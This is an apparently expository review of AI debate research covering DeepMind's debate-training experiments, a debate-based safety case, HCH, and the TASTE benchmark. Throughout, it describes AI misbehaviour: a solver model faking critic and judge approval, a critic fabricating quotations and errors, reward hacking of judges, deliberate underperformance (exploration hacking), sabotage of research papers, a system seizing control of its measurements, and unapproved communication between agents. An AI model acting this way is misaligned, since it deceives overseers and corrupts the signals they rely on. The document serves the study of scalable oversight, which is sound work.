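Without a real opponent, Alice learned to write fake comments in which Bob found nothing wrong or the judge approved of her reasoning. She did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, always on top, and the secretary types the top one whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? Alice reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, and answered 2⁷ = 128. She wrongly assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. The secretary may already have typed it, or it may arrive at any point in the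 afternoon. If *k* of the earlier letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the total is 704. Alice followed her solution with a long passage in which "Bob can't find flaws" and the judge calls the logic clean. The real judge repeated her argument and accepted the answer.

When Alice faced a real Bob, these impersonations did not take over, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Inventing Bob's approval probably helps Alice little when the real Bob objects immediately below it. The researchers say they don't fully understand why debate kept the judge reliable.

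Bob's default instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did. But his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected a solution, and by the end he rarely conceded anything. He behaved the same way as a Bob instructed to make the strongest case against Alice.

Some of Bob's objections were good. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and she used the lowest value that her method allowed for an intermediate quantity. Bob explained in fewer than 100 words that no three positive numbers produce that value, and the judge correctly ruled against her. Other objections were bluffs. When Alice correctly solved a problem about logarithms, Bob accused her of contradicting herself over a special case. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the complaint.

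Kenton and colleagues checked whether self-play was cycling by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for about the first 40%. After that, neither clearly improved or got worse, and they found no sign of cycling.

### A weaker judge and a second chance to reply

In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so it had little chance of solving the problems itself. Ordinary RLAIF led to hacking sooner than it had with the normal judge. Adding one critique helped, and adding a rebuttal to the critique helped more. With the rebuttal, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with one critique under the normal judge. In early trials with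 the normal judge, the rebuttal had not helped. So a builder may need a longer debate only if the judge can't check much on its own.

This fits Wang's finding that more capable judges are fooled less deeply, and it suggests that an extra turn can partly make up for a judge's lack of ability.

The rebuttal didn't make the debates more honest. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely said that she had misread the problem, and Alice answered with accusations in capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did after a critique alone. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative reason for optimism about extra turns, but say the players' later turns were not what they had hoped for.

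### Players told to mislead

The team also instructed Alice to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. At first she did, sometimes clumsily. In one solution, she wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. In another, she showed that her method found no solution and then gave 1,024 anyway. The judge miscalculated a root and wrote that 1,024 was the known answer. It then noticed its mistake and ruled against her.

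A wrong answer is usually harder to defend than a right one, so Alice learned during training to ignore the instruction. With the normal judge, accuracy recovered to about the same peak as in the corresponding runs without the instruction. Accuracy recovered both with and without Bob, so the recovery isn't evidence for debate. Debate again reached a higher peak and kept the judge more reliable.

The team also told Bob to make the weakened judge reach wrong verdicts. He kept fabricating errors to the end and the judge kept believing him, but Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as with a normal Bob. As in Wells and Velja's runs, the answers improved although the verdicts got worse. The researchers call the experiment a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to deceive through training might not stop as easily as one following a prompt.

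### What failed, and what Bob found hard

The team also tried remedies other than debate. One was to have the judge choose the better of two solutions, since a correct solution could expose a wrong one. In a preliminary run, Alice learned to fool this judge faster, because it preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Another was to have Alice write short numbered steps, which were meant to be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in ordinary RLAIF, perhaps because the format made the mathematics harder for her.

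Early debates that allowed draws or used a fixed critic did no better than ordinary RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training Bob alongside Alice is essential, whereas Arcadia Alignment found that a prompted critic was nearly as good as an optimized one. Both could be right, since Alice may need a full training run to learn to get past a fixed critic. But the DeepMind runs were preliminary and the paper gives no figures for them, so a team with little money still has reason to try a fixed critic first.

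A further experiment used the answer key to train Bob while Alice stayed fixed. Bob learned to classify her solutions well when he was rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when he was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. So a critic can learn to spot wrong solutions, as Elasky and colleagues' condition requires, and still have trouble persuading the judge.

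Part of the difficulty may be that the judge was instructed to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was. Flawed reasoning can lead to a correct answer, so a judge who accepts Bob's objection may still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer is correct, which removes some of Debate's theoretical advantage.

Hacking also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematics did. When the reward was based on true answers, the model got much more reward on the training problems than on the test problems. With a judge, the difference was much smaller. The contrast was sharper when the model trained on only a fifth of the problems. A trick that works on a judge for one problem will probably work for many others, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. The researchers therefore warn that if a model can fool the judge on even a few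 problems, it might learn to try the same tricks on all of them.

### What the word limit costs

All these debates needed the word limit. Without it, Bob's critiques kept getting longer. The judge was biased toward length, and Bob soon won on almost every problem. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers think "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

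Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, with similar accuracy. At 150 words, Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy stayed stable. The team did not report success with any longer limit. The limit applies only to what the judge sees, so Bob's private reasoning could still be any length.

Bob can explain in a hundred words that no three positive numbers produce a certain value, but that may be too few to explain a subtle error in a long proof to a judge who doesn't know the field. If he can't explain it, the judge accepts the solution and training rewards the error. The word limit therefore weakens the opponent most on the problems where a judge most needs one. Tests on contest mathematics are unlikely to show how much this matters, because the solutions are short.

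The 2018 proposal also called for short statements, but it relied on many turns to reach the disputed point. Kenton and colleagues tested at most three turns and found only limited support for adding more. They suggest that different protocols, new rules for the judge or a stronger judge might allow longer critiques. Until someone shows that, a builder has to find a workable length limit by trial, which is difficult on a task without an answer key.

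Kenton and colleagues are less troubled by Bob's dishonesty than by how he argues. A developer keeps only Alice's first answer, so they compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth, and say that he may lie if this leads to better answers from Alice. This abandons part of the 2018 hope that both debaters would tell the truth. But they admit that Bob fell short even by that standard. Alongside specific objections, he used capital letters and told the judge that it had to reject a solution because it had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. They attribute his advantage to speaking second, since he can tailor his attack to Alice's solution while she has to prepare for any attack he might make.

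### Why Wells and Velja's judge got worse

Wells and Velja used nearly the same game, but their judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues point to the difference in problems as an explanation. Wells and Velja's model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of its problems, whereas the Gemini model still had to learn both to solve its problems and to criticize solutions. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and updated all of the model's weights.

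The length of the critiques may matter as much as speaking last. Wells and Velja's limit of 768 tokens comes to more than 500 words, over three times the longest limit at DeepMind. Their critic came to win much as Bob did in DeepMind's runs without a limit. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also spoke last in the main DeepMind experiment, where the judge stayed reliable. But the two projects also differed in their models, judges, problems and training methods, and nobody has changed only the word limit.

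### What an outside team could repeat

Debate training takes more compute than ordinary RLAIF because it needs more steps to reach its peak and every exchange includes a critique as well as a solution. Its code is also more complicated. Because Alice and Bob share one set of weights, learning one role may interfere with the other. Separate models would avoid this but need twice the memory. The paper gives no total in dollars or computing time, and readers can't calculate either one because it reports progress as a percentage of each run.

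Outsiders can't replicate Google DeepMind's debate training exactly. Google DeepMind could train every weight of a Gemini model, and outsiders can't obtain those weights. The mathematics problems and the reinforcement learning algorithm are also proprietary.

Much of the design is public. The paper provides the reward rules, the method of sampling turns, several sample debates, and the instructions for Alice, Bob and the judge, including the players' instructions to mislead. The judge is a model that Google offers publicly. A team could combine these with an open model, a standard training algorithm and past contest problems, but would have to set the learning rate, the batch size and the penalty for long critiques by trial and error. It would also have to find problems that the open model can't already solve.

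Such a team should also test more than one judge. Wang found that with judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, hacking leveled off at between 0.37 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the judge.

The main comparison at DeepMind took eight training runs. Wells and Velja spent about $250 on each of theirs, so eight would cost about $2,000 at that rate, though longer private reasoning and eight verdicts per exchange would raise the cost considerably. Two smaller experiments could be more informative per dollar. One would repeat Wells and Velja's debates, changing only the critiques, which would be limited to 100 words. The other would run ordinary RLAIF at the lower learning rate that debate used, to see how long its accuracy lasts without an opponent.

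## What the authors and others say is still missing

Kenton and colleagues could tell that their model had improved because they had the answers to its problems. A developer who wants to rely on a model for problems with no known answers needs some other reason to trust it. In safety-critical industries, engineers set out such reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) outlined a safety case for a model trained by Debate. One of them was Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence it needs doesn't exist yet.

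### The safety case for Debate

The sketch describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research. One copy of the model advises the developers and can't run code. Another works in an offline data center, where it receives a question from the developers, experiments for about 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data center. Each run replaces one to two weeks of human work. The main worry is sabotage, such as faked data or a false claim in the paper. The company doesn't ask the model questions that involve value judgments.

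Buhl and colleagues would have the company defend four claims:

1. The game rewards correct answers. If both players play close to their best, the model is wrong in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
2. Training has brought the model close to that best play.
3. In use, the share of wrong answers stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A model that is wrong that often still can't do unacceptable harm.

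### Does the game reward correct answers?

Nobody can check this claim directly, because the answers are too hard for the judge. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare Debate with an imaginary process, *M*, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. *M* serves much the same purpose for Debate as HCH does for iterated amplification. *M* would take far too long to run, so Debate is trained to reach the same answers with less computation. The company then has to show that Debate's answers match *M*'s, and that *M* is usually right.

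Buhl and colleagues want a proof for the agreement. They saw obfuscated arguments as the main threat and hoped that prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, would deal with it. That proof and the simpler protocol of October 2026 have since appeared, so this part of the case has advanced the most. But both protocols work only for arguments whose conclusions survive a few small mistakes. Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to show that research questions have such arguments, and they left the space for that evidence blank. They consider a failure here safe because the protocol would give no answer, but the system would then be of little use to the company.

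*M* itself could be wrong for several reasons. An experienced researcher may know from many past cases that a project will fail but be unable to prove it step by step. Buhl and colleagues think this is especially likely in AI research. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only the ends of branches wouldn't notice. Barnes and Christiano's team invented cross-examination to catch this trick, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

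Human judges' random mistakes should average out during training, but mistakes they share will not. The company has to limit both how far people's verdicts are from the truth and how far the model that stands in for those people is from their verdicts. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates on questions with known answers, but note that good results there might not carry over to other questions. They also don't know how small a shared error has to be. They expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and later results give no reason to disagree. In Carro and colleagues' study, people judging unfamiliar science were still often wrong after reading a debate.

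### Does training find the honest strategy?

A game can reward honesty and still be impossible to train on. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving co-founded, said in its June 2026 launch announcement that Debate is "useless" if practical training can't reach the safe strategies.

Buhl and colleagues first want proof that good players exist who don't need unrealistic computing power. Specifically, Bob should need at most polynomially more computation than Alice. The published proof for prover-estimator debate doesn't meet this requirement, because the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims at each split.

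The company must also show that training has settled, which is the easiest part to check. In the DeepMind experiment, neither player clearly improved after the first 40% or so of training. But by then Bob rarely conceded anything and sometimes bluffed. The lack of further improvement doesn't show whether the rules rewarded bluffing or training had stopped short of the best play.

The hardest part is to rule out exploration hacking, Buhl and colleagues' term for a model deliberately avoiding better strategies. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model could hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. The company would need evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to get that evidence and called this a major gap. They also described their belief that exploration hacking is the main danger at this stage as "mostly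 a hunch".

They list several ideas for closing the gap. One is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly drops, she probably wasn't holding back. A small team could run this test with ordinary debate-training code, but in self-play Bob starts as the same model as Alice and might hold back too. Another is to treat the best of many attempts by a trusted model as the minimum a trained model should be able to find. Arcadia Alignment's imitation of training uses the same kind of selection, though for a different purpose. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported that weaker judges and longer debates slowed recovery from deliberate underperformance.

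Better exploration also helps only if the reward is right. If the judge is easy to fool, a model that explores more will find more ways to fool it.

### Does honesty last, and how many errors are tolerable?

A model may behave differently once it is at work, because the questions are new or because it was only pretending during training. Buhl and colleagues would therefore never stop training. The players debate every answer and every action, and the company retrains the model after every *k* decisions. Suppose one bad decision can cost at most *L*, and the model makes *T* decisions in all. Compared with a perfectly aligned model, the total loss then grows no faster than

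*Lk*√*T* + *L*ε′*T*.

That is *Lk*/√*T* + *L*ε′ per decision. The first term shrinks as the model keeps working and retraining, but the second doesn't, because it comes from errors that training against this judge doesn't remove. If a single decision can cause a catastrophe, *L* is enormous and the next retraining comes too late, so the case covers only low-stakes settings.

For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every remaining error is a deliberate step in a plan. The company estimates how many bad actions sabotage would take, then shows that the model can't take that many in one run. They call this calculation straightforward, but it needs more than an average error rate. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 1% of actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. The expected number is 10, and if bad actions occur independently, the chance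 of 20 or more is about 0.3%. But a model could concentrate its bad actions in one run, so they wouldn't be independent, and the average alone guarantees only that the chance is at most 50%. The company would need a limit on bad actions in each run, which is harder to establish.

A separately trained checker also debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 50% chance of passing each debate, independent of the others, ten debates would stop it 99.9% of the time. Extra debates wouldn't help if the paper relied on a mistake that the judge always makes.

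The runs must also be unable to coordinate, or their errors could add up. METR's findings about unapproved communication between agents make this harder to assume. The sketch also works through only one danger, sabotage through papers. Malicious code, an escape from the data center, and the copy that advises the developers would each need a separate argument.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes how AI researchers use safety cases in general. In established practice, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers have mostly used it to justify a finished system at deployment. The criticism only partly fits Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which prescribes the training method and continues through deployment. But they did start from a technique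 they wanted to use and then looked for a setting where it would be safe enough.

The sketch may be most useful as a list of research problems. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how AISI's alignment team used safety cases to break its work into problems that people could tackle in parallel. An outside team could work on one of these problems, such as measuring the errors that judges share, without training a model.

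### HCH has no comparable document

Nobody seems to have written a safety case for HCH. The closest thing is an assessment by Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, which applies the same four criteria to each proposal. Two of them concern safety. Outer alignment asks whether people would want a model that really pursued the goal it was trained on. Inner alignment asks whether training produces a model that pursues that goal and not some other one. The remaining two concern cost and ability. These are his assessments of amplification by imitation and of Debate:

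| Criterion | Amplification by imitation | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Depends on who is in the tree and how they work | Depends on whether honest and helpful arguments win |
| Inner alignment | Depends on whether a person helped by an earlier model can detect deception | Depends on whether debaters can expose deception in each other |
| Can a leading developer afford the training? | Probably for mental work, unless the models keep failing inspection | Self-play has worked in games, but human judges are slow |
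| Could the result do the work people want? | Only if people can split the hard tasks | Yes in theory, but no real debater is unlimited |

To address inner alignment, Hubinger supplemented both proposals with tools for examining what happens inside a model. In amplification, a person and the previous model would use these tools to inspect the new model each time the target of training changed. Together, the inspectors are at least as strong as the system the new model learned to imitate. The new model may still become stronger than its inspectors if it finds a more efficient way to do the same work, which it must do for distillation to be worthwhile. The experiments in which repeated self-distillation weakened a model's refusals suggest that there would be problems for the inspectors to find.

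In Debate, Alice would examine Bob's internals and show the judge any evidence of deception. Hubinger saw two difficulties with this. Alice seems to need deceptive models to practice on before she can learn to catch them. Also, in his version one player has to defend an answer it doesn't believe, so a developer can't simply forbid all deceptive thinking. Neither Wells and Velja nor the DeepMind team tried letting one player examine the other's internals, and their critics saw only what the other player wrote.

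Some of Hubinger's other assessments are now out of date. Model judges have removed the delay that human judges would cause, but they have introduced judge hacking. Hubinger had warned that training against a model of the judge could create its own safety problems. He also suggested that arguments with many parts might be harder to defend, whether or not they were true. Later that year, Barnes and Christiano reported almost the opposite problem, that a false argument can be harder to refute when it has many parts.

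A safety case for HCH could follow the structure of the one for Debate, with HCH in place of *M*. The company would have to show that the tree gives good answers, that the trained model gives nearly the same answers, and that it continues to do so in deployment. The five puzzles of 2018 provide some evidence that training can match the tree on simple tasks. The only work on whether a tree of people gives good answers is Ought's, which was inconclusive. Exploration might be less of a problem than in Debate, because a model that learns by imitation is given the answer and doesn't have to discover it.

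### What the authors said later

In 2023, Wei Dai asked whether researchers had lost interest in Debate and iterated amplification because of obfuscated arguments. Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment work, said that OpenAI still planned to pursue this research. He had never seen good reason to think these methods would scale indefinitely, and he didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for a while in alignment research, the work he cared about most. He thought outsiders had heard little about it because language models hadn't been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques.

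Christiano agreed that neither method was likely to scale indefinitely. He thought indefinite scaling would take major new ideas, which he was working on, and that obfuscated arguments were a big part of the obstacle. But he saw little sign that they were a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems. Most research on splitting tasks and on debate had run into "more boring practical issues".

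He also said that splitting tasks was part of the default plan at all the main AI companies. Because the approach benefits from scale, he thought it made sense for researchers elsewhere to emphasize it less. His main regret was working on it too early, with GPT-3. Results from recursive language models partly support him, since GPT-5 handled deep recursion better than a weaker model did. However, Wells and Velja, working on a small budget, found an important failure in debate training, so small teams can still contribute.

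Christiano also explained that he had kept the earlier work's aim of having overseers judge an AI system's proposed actions before anyone carried them out. A city that judged a transit plan this way might reject a good plan because the system knew something about the consequences that the overseers did not. If the city instead built the line and rewarded the system for measured results, a capable system could get more reward by taking control of the measurements. Christiano understood Leike to give results a larger role. Christiano thought neither problem was serious yet but expected both to grow.

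Dai thought companies should have much stronger theoretical foundations before they tried to build a human-level alignment researcher. In practice, the burden of proof was on critics, who had to persuade companies to stop. The safety case for Debate, published two years later, accepts in principle that the burden belongs to the companies.

Irving has since become more pessimistic in public. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, he said that no oversight method now in use is certain to work at scale. He also said that obfuscated arguments have no good solution and that amplification faces the same problem. He said this after co-writing the paper on prover-estimator debate, which is a reason not to treat its theorem as a solution. His view is consistent with the questions the theorem leaves open, such as how to train Bob and what to do about unstable arguments.

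Irving also thinks today's debates reveal little about superhuman ones, because models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns, while people can debate for hours. This is consistent with the trained debates so far, none of which had more than a few turns. He compares a weak judge to a weak opponent in Go. A program that trains against a fixed weak player learns moves that work only on that player, and a strong player then beats it easily.

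Irving argues that developers may not be able to find and fix such faults as they do other problems. If bad oversight produces a weak model, the developer eventually notices and tries again, but if it produces a capable model with harmful aims, there may be no second attempt. Irving says he and Dario Amodei, his co-author on the Debate paper and now the head of Anthropic, already disagreed about this around 2018. Amodei expected good behavior to carry over as models grew, while Irving expects an abrupt change when they pass human ability. Irving now puts most hope in combining scalable oversight with a better understanding of how models learn and how they acquire personalities.

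Irving was chief scientist at AISI and now holds the same post at Resolution. Jacob Pfau, who worked on both the safety case and AISI's research on debate, moved with him. Resolution aims to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It has several lines of research, including debate, and intends to publish openly by default.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported on September 9 that Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He is a senior technical advisor at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from all model evaluations and matters involving OpenAI. In the foundation's announcement, he said that alignment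 "remains a difficult technical problem". A team with questions about HCH can't count on him having time to answer them.

### Who can judge alignment research?

Leike and the safety case both describe the same first use, supervising AI systems that do alignment research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well people and models can judge such research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The test is to say which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

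At first, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, and counting only judgments they were strongly confident in, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised the estimated agreement to 77%. The human score of 77% therefore applies to pairs chosen because people agreed on them, and a typical pair is harder to judge.

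The effect of discussion is mildly encouraging for Debate. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two who had talked separately, so the rise in agreement isn't just due to people giving in to whoever they talked to. But part of the rise may come from dropping the less confident judgments, and some of the disagreements had arisen only because someone misread a proposal.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favorite in 60% of pairs. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and nearly all the models' scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention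 to how closely each one answers it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so a model can be good at other work and still judge research proposals poorly.

These scores measure agreement with experts, who could be wrong, not whether a project would succeed. The conditions also limited both the researchers and Fable 5. One reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 used very little computation and couldn't search the web.

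TASTE measures how well a judge does without debate, which is where training would start. If the judge's verdicts are close to random, the reward is mostly noise, and any consistent bias in the judge becomes the easiest thing to learn. An obvious next experiment is to have two models argue about each pair before the judge decides. Baig and colleagues share the test with safety researchers who ask, so a small team could try this. With 92 pairs, the experiment could detect only a large improvement.

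### Can AI agents fill in the missing guidance?

Building HCH or Debate requires many decisions that the published texts leave open. AI agents may be able to do some of this work. Resolution considers automated experiments feasible now because coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025.

Experiments could fill in some of the details missing from Debate. A team with an answer key could have agents try different word limits, learning rates, speaking orders and instructions to the judge. At Wells and Velja's prices, 20 training runs would cost about $5,000. The results could replace much of the practical knowledge that only DeepMind's team has.

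The agents would still need the right measure of success. In Wells and Velja's runs, an agent told only to raise the proposer's accuracy would have reported success and missed the judge's decline. Irving notes that deployed models still hack their rewards even though developers have tried hard to stop it, so an agent might also raise the score without improving the debates. The best settings for contest mathematics may also be wrong for questions with no answer key, where no score would reveal the mistake.

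Filling other gaps requires judgment. When Guan and Hou's attempt at prover-estimator debate failed, someone had to decide whether the protocol or their version of it was at fault. HCH raises similar questions, including which person to copy and what instructions to give. An agent can read every post and comment on the subject and propose an answer, but the TASTE results give little reason to trust it to choose between two plausible answers. Resolution acknowledges that models lack the research judgment of the best people, and plans to have its human researchers supply it.

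Resolution expects agents to be more useful for theoretical work, because a computer can check a proof. Agents might, for example, reduce the millions of human judgments that the 2023 debate protocol theoretically requires. But Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. The first version of the prover-estimator theorem failed because of how it defined stability. A proof checker could have exposed the error, but someone would still have had to find a better definition.
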